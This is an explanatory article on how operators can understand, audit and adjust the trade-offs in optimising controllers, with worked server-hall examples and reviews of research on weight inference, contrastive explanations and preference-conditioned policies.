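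To check the method, Porcari and colleagues applied it to a model predictive controller whose weights they knew. They varied only its planning horizon:

| | Weight on error 1 | Weight on error 2 | Weights on the two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 and 1 |
| Inferred, horizon of 10 steps | 0.265 | 0.112 | 0.99 and 1.01 |
| Inferred, horizon of 5 steps | 0.014 | 0.041 | 1.06 and 0.95 |

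With a horizon of 10, the method came fairly close to the true weights. With a horizon of 5, it estimated that the first error matters about a third as much as the second, although its true weight is three times as large. The method assumes that the controller plans over the whole 30-step run. A controller that plans only five steps ahead counts less of the benefit of correcting an error, so it behaves like one with a lower weight on errors.

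The inferred weights are still useful for predicting the controller. With a horizon of 5, they reproduced the recorded runs more closely than the true weights did, so an engineer making predictions should prefer them. But they would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know what the designers specified.

The inferred trade-off also depends on the form of objective the engineer allows. In their other test, Porcari and colleagues used a pendulum controller whose objective gave the angle a weight of 1,000 and the speed a weight of 100. Near the upright position, the method inferred weights of 11.7 for the angle and 28.3 for the speed, plus a large term that multiplies the two. Without such terms, it inferred 63.9 and 49.0, so the angle seemed to matter more. Porcari and colleagues consider the version with the extra term a more accurate description of what the controller optimises. It fits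 the runs better, but the controller's real objective contained no such term.

### A limit mistaken for a preference

Both of these controllers had no limits, so the tests could not reveal the method's most dangerous error. Imagine an observer of the server hall with λ = 1 and a limit of 2 °C above target. The observer knows the price of cooling, p euros a degree, and the formula for discomfort, but not λ or the limit, and therefore calculates

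λ = p / (0.8d)

At a price of 2 euros per degree, the hall is 2 °C above target, which gives an estimate of λ = 1.25. The true value is 1, and the estimate is too high because the limit determined the temperature.

The error becomes visible once the price of cooling changes:

| Price (euros per degree) | Actual temperature (°C above target) | λ that the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 1.5 | 1 |
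| 1.60 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 3.00 | 2 | 1.875 |

The inferred λ rises with the price while the temperature stays constant, which is a strong sign of a limit. If a preference explained the temperature, λ would be the same at every price. An observer with records from only the 2-euro period would expect the hall to drift to 3 °C when the price reaches 3 euros. Someone who fitted a single λ to all the records would get a value between those inferred at the separate prices, and could easily dismiss the poor fit as noise.

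Anyone who infers weights should therefore use records from periods with different prices or loads, and ask for a list of the limits. For learned controllers, engineers should also log both the command the policy computes and the command that reaches the equipment. If a local safety check like the one in Google's data centres changes the command, the limit is outside the learned policy, so retraining the policy with other weights won't remove it.

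### Retraining without one habit

An operator can't tell from the weights which behaviours make up the trade-off. A cooling controller might save money by chilling the hall before a hot afternoon, or by letting it warm up at night. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) measures what such behaviours contribute to the trade-off in simulated robots whose controllers take the weights as an input.

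One method records a controller at one setting of the weights for 25 runs of up to 500 steps, then cuts the records into 20-step pieces. A program sorts similar pieces into groups. The method then trains one copy of the controller on all the records and one further copy for each group, leaving that group out. If leaving out a group makes the robot faster but increases its energy use, compared with the copy trained on all the records, the behaviour in that group was saving energy but slowing the robot down.

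This happened with a two-legged running robot whose controller gave speed and energy saving equal weight. Without one group, the speed score rose from 1,781 to 2,387 and the energy-saving score fell from 2,129 to 1,813. Images of the group show short, slow hops, which fits these numbers. (The paper's discussion describes the effect the wrong way round.)

To rank the groups, Rajapakse and colleagues calculate the relative loss in each objective, multiply it by that objective's weight and take the difference:

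score = |w₁ΔR₁ − w₂ΔR₂|

A group whose removal hurts both objectives equally gets a low score when the weights are equal. This is deliberate because such a loss may only mean that the copy had too little good data to learn from. The published scores for the running robot were calculated without the weights. Its top score of 0.488 should be 0.244, below the 0.363 of a swimming robot at the same setting.

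A bigger problem is that the copies can differ from the original controller. At one setting, the swimming robot's copy trained on all the records scored 69.8 on speed, 18.4 points more than the original. Leaving out a group of records changed the copy's score by at most 19.5 points, so the copying error was nearly as large as the biggest effect the method measured there. The results also include no repeated training runs, so some of the differences between copies may be due to chance.

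When speed had three times the weight of energy, leaving out any one group changed the running and swimming robots' scores by less than 5 percent. Perhaps no single habit mattered at that weighting, or perhaps the groups didn't match the habits that did. Each group requires another round of training, so the method suits a design review better than a control room.

### Imitating the controller with readable rules

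Engineers can also train a simple model to copy the controller's actions. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Yin, Lam and Watson, 2026) uses a model made of IF-THEN rules. For a cart that balances a pole, one rule is that if the pole's angular velocity and angle are both negative, the force is about −21,300. The rules are fuzzy, meaning a condition can be partly true. For example, a velocity might count mostly as "negative" and slightly as "neutral". The model averages the rules' outputs, giving more weight to rules whose conditions hold better.

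The procedure starts by sampling many states, recording the controller's action in each, and fitting the rules to these state-action pairs. To explain one situation, it samples states close to that situation. Yin and colleagues then add samples from the whole range of states. Finally, they use the rules to control a simulated cart and adjust them until the pole moves as it does under the original controller.

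The results show why the later steps matter. Rules fitted only to nearby states had a typical error of 5 in the force, compared with 103 for rules fitted to the whole range. But when each set of rules controlled the cart, the rules fitted to nearby states had a slightly larger error in the pole's angle, 0.025 compared with 0.023. This is because the pole soon moves from the region where it starts into others, where those rules had no data. Adding samples from the whole range raised the force error to 8 but cut the angle error to 0.003. After the final step, the force error was 2.5 and the angle error was 0.001.

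Yin and colleagues also tested a learned controller that steers a robot around obstacles. On four maps, their rules reproduced 74 to 80 percent of the variation in the controller's output, compared with 24 to 29 percent for LIME's linear formula. However, the output was only the size of the difference between the two wheel speeds, so the rules explain how sharply the robot turns but not whether it turns left or right. These experiments also used simulated people to consult the explanations.

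The main drawback for an operator interested in trade-offs is that the rules contain no objectives. The rule "If the hall is warm and the servers are busy, run the fans at 80 percent" helps an operator predict the fans, but it doesn't show how much money the controller will spend to avoid a degree of heat. To find that out, an engineer would have to run the rules in a simulator and record both cost and temperature. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn more generally in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that such an explanation describes an approximation of the policy, not the policy itself, and that an approximation trained on recorded cases may fail in new ones. Operators are most likely to need an explanation in unusual situations, where the approximation is least reliable.

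### Fidelity tests that any reader can demand

A supplier can make any of these methods look good with well-chosen examples. A buyer who wants better evidence can ask for three tests, none of which requires knowing how the controller works internally.

One way to test the method is to have someone else set up controllers with known weights and limits, then check whether the method recovers them. The set should include two that look alike, such as the hall with λ = 1 and a 2 °C limit and the hall with λ = 1.25 and no limit. If the price never changes, behaviour alone can't distinguish them, and the method should report that both explanations fit. With records from several prices, it should tell them apart.

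Testers cannot safely treat the weights used to train a controller as the correct answer about its trade-offs, because training may not produce the intended behaviour. Examples include the Pacman controller with equal weights and the Chinese data centre controller that barely responded to a tenfold weight. To check reward decomposition, testers can instead run the controller many times in a simulator from the same state, force the action in question, and add up the resulting rewards for each objective. Juozapaitis and colleagues could calculate the correct values exactly in their grid world. The forecasts from drQ and SARSA ended up with almost no error, while those from HRA remained far off.

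**The explanation should predict unseen actions.** The supplier builds the explanation from some of the records, and the buyer tests it on whole days that the supplier never saw, including days with unusual prices or loads. The buyer should compare its predictions with a simple guess. In a server hall where conditions change slowly, guessing that the fans will do what they did five minutes ago may be right most of the time, so the test should concentrate on moments when the controller changes its actions. If the explanation is a stand-in for the controller, it should also run the plant in simulation, since Yin and colleagues' nearby rules matched the force well but still got the pole's movement wrong.

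**Explanations should be stable under small changes.** The tester changes the state by no more than the sensors' error and requests the explanation again. If neither the action nor its expected results change much, the explanation shouldn't either. Short explanations can fail this test even when the numbers behind them are sound. Suppose A's lead on energy in the earlier comparison were 1.02 instead of 2. Energy alone would still outweigh the 1 point of comfort. At 0.98 it no longer would, and the minimal explanation would become "energy and wear", although the forecast had changed by only 0.04. Showing the bars next to the short explanation would let operators see that little had changed.

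Some sudden changes in an explanation are correct, however. When the price of cooling in the hall with the limit rises past 1.60 euros a degree, the limit, rather than the weight, begins to determine the temperature. The temperature hardly changes at that point, but the reason for it is different. The tester should therefore include a few known switching points like this one and fail any explanation that stays the same across them.

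## Showing the options the controller rejected

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still not help an operator decide whether to object. Bars and multipliers mostly describe the option the controller chose, and operators can usually judge an option more easily when they can compare it with another.

Suppose the operator of the hall with λ = 1 and the 2 °C limit asks, "Why not 1 °C above target?" A contrastive explanation answers by comparing the controller's choice with the alternative that the operator named:

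| | 2 °C (chosen) | 1 °C (rejected) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (euros an hour) | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Discomfort (points) | 1.6 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Total at λ = 1 | 7.6 | 8.4 | +0.8 |

Another degree of cooling would cost 2 euros an hour, but under the controller's weight it is worth only 1.20 euros. The operator has little reason to dispute the 2 euros, which follow from the price of cooling, but may well disagree with the 1.20 euros, which depend on a judgement about how much discomfort matters. Anyone who thinks a point of discomfort is worth more than 1.67 euros (2 divided by 1.2) would prefer 1 °C to 2 °C.

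Even if the operator wins that argument, the best temperature at λ = 1.67 is 1.5 °C above target, not 1 °C, which is best only at λ = 2.5. The operator should therefore ask for a different weight and let the controller find the temperature.

The answer to "Why not 3 °C?" is different, because only the limit rules it out. At 3 °C the hall would save 2 euros an hour and gain 2 points of discomfort, so the total would still be 7.6 and the weights would favour neither temperature. It would be false to answer that "the saving is not worth the extra heat".

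### Generating the alternatives

Operators can't name an alternative if they don't know what else was possible. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, generate alternatives automatically. In their example, a robot crosses a building and tries to save time, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas. Its planner works with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next and the costs. The planner minimises a weighted sum of the three costs. The method has five steps:

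1. The designer ties each cost to things that people recognise. Every location has a type of area (public, semi-private or private), and every movement has a distance and a density of obstacles. The program calculates travel time, collisions and intrusiveness from these.
2. The planner finds the best route and its expected results.
3. The program takes one objective at a time and demands an improvement of a certain size. It gives that objective a very small weight, keeps the other weights and solves the problem again. The result is a route that achieves the improvement while giving up as little as possible elsewhere.
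4. If no route can improve an objective, the text states that it already has its best possible value.
5. Otherwise, a template fills in what would improve, what would get worse and by how much, next to a map of the alternative route. It ends by stating that the improvement is not worth the loss.

The slides *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) give the example of a planned route that takes 5 minutes, has 0.2 expected collisions, and is somewhat intrusive. A more direct route would take 4 minutes, but it would have 0.4 expected collisions and be very intrusive.

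Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the designers made up a penalty for each type of area. A total of these penalties means nothing to a user, so the text instead gives the number of locations on the route that are somewhat or very intrusive. The hall's discomfort points could similarly be replaced with, for example, the number of hours a day the hall spends in each temperature range.

Designers still have to decide how large an improvement to require. If the improvement is tiny, the alternative is almost identical to the chosen plan and explains little. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest setting a larger minimum as a soft limit, which lets the program accept a smaller improvement.

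Close alternatives, however, reveal the weight more precisely. With λ = 1 and no limit, the hall runs at 2.5 °C. An operator who learns that the controller rejected both 2 °C and 3 °C can infer that λ lies between 0.91 and 1.11. Learning that it rejected full cooling and no cooling narrows λ only to between 0.67 and 2.

The method can also find compromises that a weighted sum never selects. If the plant with three operating modes is running in the safe but expensive mode and the program requires a lower cost, the method finds the middle mode, (6, 6).

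Limits also make this explanation incomplete. In the hall with the limit, no permitted temperature is cheaper than 2 °C, so step 4 would correctly report that energy cost is already as low as it can be, but not that the limit is the reason. To report that, the program would also have to solve the problem without the limit, as when explaining a single action.

### The robot experiment

Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They recruited 106 people and excluded seven who gave invalid answers to check questions. The other 99 each received a list of prices, such as 1 dollar per second of travel time, to use as their own priorities. Each participant judged whether each of three robot plans was the best available option by those prices. The robot's plan was the best option in half the scenarios, and in the other half the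 robot had planned with different priorities.

Everyone saw the route on a map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty participants also saw between one and three alternatives, with explanations of why the robot had rejected them. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. Odds are not the same as chances, so this doesn't mean that people were right 3.8 times as often. For an average participant and an average question, the published regression implies these rates of correct answers:

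| | Plan matched the participant's priorities | Plan did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Without alternatives | 68% | 44% |
| With alternatives | 89% | 75% |

Without alternatives, people did slightly worse than chance on the plans that did not match their priorities, and they were as confident about those plans as about the others. According to Garlan's slides, they tended to agree with the robot. This is worrying because operators need to notice such mismatches. The explanations also raised confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4.

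The task was easier than an operator's job because participants had exact prices, so they could add up the cost of each alternative and compare it with the cost of the robot's plan. Few operators could put a price on a collision. The experiment also had no group that saw the alternatives without the sentence justifying their rejection, so the numbers alone may have produced the whole benefit.

Garlan's slides describe a further step that was still in progress in 2021. The user asks, "Why not B?", and the planner adds the question as a constraint, solves the problem again and reports what would change. Users can also ask about the order of events, for instance why the robot doesn't wait until somebody has moved an obstacle. They can then refine the question and ask again.

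### Where a change of weight changes the behaviour

People who have to approve the weights need an overview of the kinds of behaviour different weights would produce, not just a few comparisons. Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2022) build such an overview in *Explaining Quality Attribute Tradeoffs in Automated Planning for Self-Adaptive Systems*. Their program tries about 200 evenly spread combinations of weights, uses a planner to find the best plan for each, and searches the plans for patterns.

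One example is a robot in a building with 69 locations. A clustering algorithm sorted its 215 plans into four groups, which the researchers named collision-avoidant (35 percent of the plans), intrusiveness-avoidant (34 percent), fast (18 percent) and balanced (13 percent). An owner can discuss four named strategies much more easily than 215 individual plans.

Another technique, decision tree learning, finds the weights at which a particular decision changes. Wohlrab and colleagues applied it to a simulated fleet of drones that has to detect targets without being shot down. At one point in the mission, the decision depended on the weight for avoiding destruction, which can range from 0 to 1:

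| Weight on avoiding destruction | Decision |
|---|---|
| Below 0.82 | Descend by two levels |
| From 0.82 to just below 0.91 | Stay at the same altitude |
| 0.91 or higher | Climb by one level |

Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.8 would change nothing at this point, but raising it further to 0.95 would make the fleet climb instead of descend. Anyone changing such a weight should know these thresholds. They apply only to one situation in one mission, so the software would have to recalculate them whenever conditions change.

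The overview's main charts have only two dimensions, which captured between 56 and 78 percent of the variation in the data for the two systems. The charts take some statistical training to read, and Wohlrab and colleagues did not test whether they help people. The program would also never find the plant's (6, 6) mode, because it varies only the weights.

### From hundreds of options to a few

With five objectives, the options worth considering can number in the hundreds, although people usually want only one, according to Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, a survey of methods for supporting such choices. Four kinds of chart are common:

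| Chart | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel coordinates | Each objective has a vertical axis, and each option is a line across all of them | Hundreds of lines become a tangle |
| Pairwise scatter plots | Each pair of objectives has its own chart | Four objectives need 6 charts and ten need 45, and it is hard to follow one option through all of them |
| Heat map | Each option is a row of coloured cells, one per objective | Small differences in colour are hard to judge |
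| Radar chart | Each objective is a spoke, and each option is a closed shape | Shapes overlap when there are more than a few options |

Parallel coordinates give the best overview, and the other charts help with the details. Software can reduce the clutter of lines by highlighting the best option for each objective, but the survey warns that these extremes may not be the most suitable. In the hall without a limit, they would be full cooling and no cooling. Software can also compress many objectives into two or three dimensions, but this distorts the distances between options. The survey also cites research suggesting that people can consider only so many dimensions at once, which would limit how much a better chart can help.

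A common remedy is to sort the options into groups with similar results and show one option from each, but this can hide important differences. A hall that stays 2 °C above target all day and a hall that alternates between 1 °C and 3 °C above target have the same average temperature and the same average bill, 6 euros an hour. If the software groups options by these two averages, it will treat the halls as equivalent, even though the second breaks the 2 °C limit half the time.

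*Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) groups learned controllers by their behaviour as well as their results. The method runs each controller 50 times and picks out the five states in which its choice of action matters most, measured by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values. Two controllers count as similar in behaviour if these states are similar. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for groupings that fit the results best, groupings that fit the behaviour best, and compromises between the two, so people can choose which matters more to them.

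In one test, 12 controllers drove a simulated car on a highway. All avoided collisions, so the remaining trade-off was between speed and keeping to the right. A standard algorithm grouped the controllers once by results and once by behaviour, and in most cases the two groupings agreed little more than they would by chance. People who saw only the results would therefore have learned little about how the controllers drove.

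The combined method scored higher than the standard algorithm in three of four simulated tasks, but only one difference was large:

| Task | Combined method | Standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1.73 | 1.66 |
| Robot arm | 2.46 | 2.42 |
| Mine cart | 2.61 | 2.62 |
| Lunar lander | 2.45 | 1.75 |

The score measures how well a set of groupings covers the possible compromises between results and behaviour, not whether anyone makes a better choice. Osika and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

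Osika and colleagues' highway test also shows how users can miss an unusual option. Three fast controllers had similar results, but two overtook flexibly while the third always stayed far behind the car in front. The compromise grouping still put all three together. The method requires at least two controllers in every group, so an unusual one can never have its own. For users without technical training, they suggest showing only the most typical member of each group, so those users might never learn that the third controller exists. It would be safer to also show any option that behaves very differently from the one representing its group.

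### Choosing the comparison can steer the operator

A supplier can make almost any decision look good by picking the right alternative. The hall with the limit has a total of 7.6 at 2 °C, and all of these comparisons are correct:

| Alternative shown | Its total | What the operator is likely to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C above target | 10 | The controller's choice is far better |
| 1 °C | 8.4 | The choice is better, but open to argument |
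| 1.9 °C | 7.64 | It makes almost no difference |
| 2.5 °C, which the limit forbids | 7.5 | The limit is making the score worse |

A display that always compares 2 °C with 0 °C makes the controller's choice look better by setting it against an option few people would want. Sukkerd and colleagues use only alternatives from the Pareto front, which rules out wasteful options but still allows 0 °C. Designers should choose and record the rule for selecting alternatives before they know how the comparisons will turn out, and they should let operators add their own options. A log of the alternatives shown would let a reviewer check later whether they repeatedly made the controller's choices look better.

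### Evidence without a recommendation

Even an honest comparison starts from the controller's choice. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) calls contrastive explanation "persuasive" because it gives grounds for accepting the recommended option and rejecting the rest. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which the software may narrow the options but need not recommend one. People decide which options to explore, and the software gives evidence for and against each. In his example, software for diagnosing skin lesions reduces seven possible diagnoses to three and lists the signs that support or contradict each.

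For the hall, such a screen might show 1 °C, 1.5 °C and 2 °C side by side. It would give the case for 2 °C (it is the cheapest permitted temperature) and the case against (it leaves no margin if a cooling unit fails). It would not mark any of the three as the controller's choice.

This is more work for the operator, who has to form a view, look for evidence against it and then take responsibility for the decision. Miller expects many people to dislike the extra work. He recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when people have time to explore. He also acknowledges that it doesn't help determine what matters to the people affected. The screen can show that another degree costs 2 euros an hour, but the operator or owner still has to decide whether the extra degree is worth the money.

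In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. A fact such as the age of a house counted as evidence for a price range if it was more common in that range than in the others. The model's prediction was wrong for half the houses.

| What participants saw | Agreed with a wrong prediction | Disagreed with a correct prediction |
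|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence about it | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, without the prediction | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence about all three price ranges, without the prediction | 53% | 24% |

People who saw evidence about all three ranges also gave the most accurate probabilities, and they took no longer than the others. But bad evidence could still mislead them. For one expensive house, the evidence pointed clearly to a medium price, and in a smaller follow-up study everyone with this display chose medium.

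The benefit also depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with showing the recommendation, showing evidence about all the options prevented about 21 agreements per 100 wrong predictions and caused about 7 extra disagreements per 100 correct ones. At the same rates, a model that is right 90 percent of the time would see about 2 fewer wrong agreements and 6 more wrong disagreements per 100 decisions. The approach would then be worthwhile only if accepting a bad recommendation did at least three times as much damage as rejecting a good one. That may well be the case when a plant is near its pressure limit, but probably not when a hall is half a degree too warm.

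More recent evidence is less favourable. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with help from an AI system that was right 70 percent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people who got a recommendation, people who explored evidence without one and people who had no help. But recommendations made people require less evidence before accepting a theme, even when they could also explore other interpretations. Adding a list of alternatives to a controller's choice may therefore not be enough to keep the operator's judgement independent.

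This shift, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, isn't necessarily harmful. Participants without help were very reluctant to accept a theme, and the recommendations brought them somewhat closer to neutral. Whether a lower threshold is better depends on whether wrongly accepting a theme is worse than wrongly rejecting one. Both experiments also used questions with a correct answer, but operators who agree on every fact can still disagree about how much a degree is worth.

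Time is the more practical obstacle. People took 48.5 seconds per puzzle when they explored the evidence without a recommendation, and 28.9 seconds when they got a plain recommendation. The 48.5 seconds is longer than the 30-second cycle of the controller on Google's server floor. Even with a five-minute cycle, an operator who spent that long on each decision would need almost four hours a day.

Operators can compare options before the controller acts only when the decision is slow, such as setting a new limit or weight. Planning a power grid's next day may also leave enough time, and the GridOptions tool gives grid operators sets of options to choose from. For fast decisions, the controller has to act first. If an operator asks "Why not 1 °C?" an hour later, the software can still calculate the rejected alternatives from the log that investigators would need after a failure.

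## Letting operators change the balance

An operator who has compared 2 °C with 1 °C and still disagrees with the controller needs a way to change the weight. Airline pilots already have one in the cost index, which sets the relative weight of time and fuel when the flight computer works out a flight profile. Mori (2022), in *In-flight Profile Updates by Appropriate Cost Index Selection*, notes that pilots often change it during the flight, for example because of late boarding or a congested airport.

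Operators also learn what a weight does by changing it. In the server hall without a limit, raising λ from 1 to 1.2 cools the hall by 0.42 °C and adds 83 cents an hour to the bill. The same step from 2 to 2.2 cools it by only 0.11 °C and adds 23 cents. A designer can spare operators this trial and error by labelling the slider with the temperature each setting gives at the current price. The label should also make clear that the slider does not hold a set temperature as a thermostat would, because the temperature for a given λ changes with the price.

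*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) points out that the ratio of the energy weight to the comfort weight selects the operating point. One slider is therefore enough for two objectives.

### Controllers that take the weights as an input

A model predictive controller can use a new weight in its next calculation. A learned controller can do the same only if its policy takes the weights as an input alongside the sensor readings:

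action = π(state, weights; θ)

To train such a policy, the software draws random weights at the start of each practice run and keeps them until the run ends. It scores the run by the weighted sum of the rewards and adjusts θ to raise that score. Over many runs, a single network learns to act differently for different weights.

*AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi et al., 2025) applies this method to robots and animated characters that imitate recorded movements. Its policy has seven rewards, including accurate joint angles and smooth motion. Smoothness typically needs a much higher weight on a real robot than in simulation, and engineers used to retrain the controller each time they tried a new weight. With AMOR, they tuned the weights after training and saw the effect immediately.

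The alternative is to train a separate controller for each weighting and switch between them. Engineers can then test every controller that an operator might select, but the number of controllers grows quickly with the number of objectives. In steps of 10 percent, there are 66 ways to divide the weight among three objectives and 8,008 among seven. A single policy covers all of these weightings and every one in between, so nobody can test every setting.

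Changing the weights may also fail to change the policy's behavior. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) trained adjustable policies for three video games and ran each with 30 different weightings. They calculated the rank correlation between each objective's weight and the reward earned for that objective. A value of 1 means more weight always brought more reward, 0 means no consistent relationship, and −1 means more weight always brought less reward.

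In Tetris, the three correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87. In a team battle game, the correlation for towers was 0.06, so that slider would be practically useless. In Snake, the correlation for an objective called "corpse" was −0.66, so an operator who raised its weight would usually get less of it. Common performance scores can miss such faults. Expected utility, for example, is calculated as if the policy always picks its best available behaviour for the given weights. In Snake and the battle game, a controller with no weight input scored higher on this measure than the adjustable one. Buyers should ask for each objective's correlation.

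### Three priorities for a four-legged robot

Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026), in *PROMO*, built an adjustable policy for the Unitree Go2, a dog-sized robot. The operator divides a total weight of 1 among tracking (following movement commands), stability (keeping the body level and steady) and efficiency (saving energy and effort). The training reward also covers posture and how the feet touch the ground, but the operator can't change those weights. Making these terms adjustable would have reduced the operator's control. When the researchers added them as a fourth objective, the average correlation between weights and results dropped from 0.74 to 0.45, and the share of simulated runs that ended in a fall rose from 6 to 22 percent.

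On the real robot, Mousa and colleagues tested a balanced setting and three settings that gave one objective a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. These are the averages of five runs per setting, all with the same recorded commands:

| Setting | Position error (m) | Energy (joules per metre) | Largest body tilt (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.53 | 125 | 11.2 |
| Tracking | 0.41 | 170 | 16.1 |
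| Stability | 0.54 | 132 | 9.1 |
| Efficiency | 0.62 | 102 | 10.7 |

Each setting gave the best result on its own goal. Compared with the balanced setting, position error fell by 24 percent, energy by 18 percent and tilt by 19 percent. Mousa and colleagues' headline figures are higher, at 39, 30 and 59 percent, but they come from runs a person steered with a joystick, so the commands differed between runs.

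The names of the settings can mislead operators. The tracking setting reduced position error but slightly increased speed error. In slow joystick runs, the stability setting kept the body level, but its speed error was 2.2 metres per second, compared with 0.33 for the balanced setting. An operator who chose "stability" for slow, careful work might not expect such a large speed error.

Mousa and colleagues say the weights are "not a causal explanation of every joint command", so the operator knows what the robot should prioritise but not why it lifted a particular foot. They also kept the weights fixed during each run, so the tests don't show what happens when someone changes them while the robot is walking. Leng, Wang and colleagues tested this, but only in simulation, in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025). Their humanoid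 robot balances following commands against yielding when a person pushes or pulls it. When they switched the weights every four seconds, the robot changed its behaviour smoothly without falling.

### When a formula chooses the priorities

Some decisions must be made too quickly for an operator to set the balance each time. *Geometric Pareto Control* (Wu and Scaglione, 2026) prepares the trade-offs in advance. It solves the control problem for many operating conditions and weightings of the objectives, then trains a neural network to arrange the solutions on a continuous map where similar actions lie close together. During operation, the controller locates the measured state on this map, moves towards the current priorities and converts the new position into an action.

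In a simulated power grid with 30 nodes, this took 12.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1.2 seconds for model predictive control. All 300 decisions stayed within the grid's limits, and the total cost was 0.25 percent above that of a much slower reference optimiser.

The operator does not choose the point on the map. For each objective, a formula turns an indicator δ, which runs from 0 (no concern) to 1 (most urgent), into an urgency φ and then into a share of the total priority:

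φ = exp(kδ/ε) − 1

share = (φ + ρ) / (sum of φ + ρ over all objectives)

The designers set k, ε and ρ. Suppose ρ is 1 and the grid has three objectives: relieving overloaded lines, correcting voltage and saving money. If the indicator for overloaded lines is 0.5 and the other two are 0, relieving overloads gets 58 percent of the priority when k/ε is 2 and 86 percent when it is 5. By choosing that ratio, the designers decided how much money to spend on relieving a line, possibly years before it became overloaded.

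A formula is a reasonable choice at 12.6 milliseconds per decision, but its constants need the same written reasons and approval as any other weights, and operators should be able to see the current shares. In Wu and Scaglione's test, the priorities favoured voltage at first and then moved back towards cost. An operator who couldn't see the shares might wonder why power had become expensive and then cheap again. Designers could also let operators set a minimum share for one objective and leave the fast decisions to the formula.

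### Mixing "quickly" and "safely"

Operators may find words easier to work with than weights. *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2017) describes three interfaces for choosing a robot's route by mixing "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely", each with its own colour. In the palette version, users drag colours onto a blank area, and two drags of "quickly" and one of "safely" make a mix of 67 and 33 percent. The second version has three sliders that always add up to 100, so raising one from 34 to 60 lowers the other two from 33 to 20. The third is a coloured triangle in which every point is a different mix. A map shows the available routes in grey and highlights the one that fits the current mix, so users see the result before the robot moves.

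The software computes a set of routes on the Pareto front, then picks the one whose strengths best match the proportions of the mix. This method can find compromises that a weighted sum misses. For the plant with three operating modes, it would pick the middle mode, (6, 6), for any mix that puts between about 29 and 71 percent on low cost.

In the user study, 24 people, nearly all of them students, carried out written commands such as taking "a quick and safe path". Accuracy was at least 90 percent with the palette, the sliders and the triangle. The triangle took more time and effort, apparently because people didn't know where to click. Participants rated the palette easiest to use, followed by the sliders. A fourth version, in which people drew the route themselves, was slower and less accurate.

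The 90 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because the study measured accuracy by the angle between the requested mix and the chosen one. Leaving all three words at the initial equal mix would have scored 82 percent on a command that called for two of them equally. The study also gave people instructions to turn into a mix, so it didn't test whether they could decide what the robot should do. "Safely" has no unit, so an operator can't tell from half "safely" how close the robot will come to a wall. The highlighted route shows this and may be the most useful part of the design.

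### The slider that does nothing

Suppose the hall with the 2 °C limit gets a slider for λ that runs from 0.5 to 2. It starts at λ = 1, and an operator who finds the hall too warm moves it up:

| λ | Degrees above target | Energy (euros an hour) | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | Limit |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | Limit |
| 1.2 | 2 | 6 | Limit |
| 1.25 | 2 | 6 | Weight, exactly at the limit |
| 1.5 | 1.67 | 6.67 | Weight |
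| 2 | 1.25 | 7.50 | Weight |

Moving the slider between 0.5 and 1.25, half of its range, has no effect. The operator may stop using the slider, or push it to 2 and get a much colder hall than they wanted.

A change with no visible effect can still matter later. Say the operator gives up and leaves λ at 1.2. Weeks later, the price of cooling drops to 1.20 euros a degree. With λ = 1, the hall would be 1.5 °C above target, but with the forgotten setting it is 1.25 °C above, and cooling it costs 30 cents an hour more. Nobody on shift has changed anything, so the cause is hard to find.

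The point where the slider starts to have an effect also depends on the price, so a fixed mark for it would soon be wrong. At p euros a degree, that point is p/1.6, which is 1.25 at 2 euros and 1.875 at 3 euros.

Real controllers have the same problem. In *Balancing operator's risk averseness in model predictive control*, Koo, Abraham and colleagues (2025) simulated floods at the Daecheong reservoir in South Korea and found that different weights often led to exactly the same releases of water. When a controller has a dozen limits and the process is slow, an operator can't tell by watching whether a weight has no effect or hasn't had one yet.

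### A procedure for changing a weight

A good adjustment screen therefore calculates the effect instead of leaving the operator to wait for it. For the server hall, a change could go like this:

1. **Preview.** The operator moves the slider to 1.5, and the software solves the problem again without sending anything to the equipment. The screen shows "0.33 °C cooler, 67 cents an hour more". For a learned controller, a simulator can run the policy with the new weights.
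2. **Bounds.** The owner decides how far the slider can go. At λ = 2, cooling costs at most 7.50 euros an hour at the present price. The range for a learned controller should not extend beyond the weights it saw in training. PROMO never trained with a weight below 0.1, and when Mousa and colleagues tried 100 settings in simulation, including some outside that range, the falls clustered near the extremes.
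3. **Marking the limit.** The software shades the part of the slider where the 2 °C limit decides and updates the shading whenever the price changes.
4. **Confirmation and log.** Once the operator confirms, the software records the old and new weights, the predicted effect, the time and a short reason, so that someone can review the change later.
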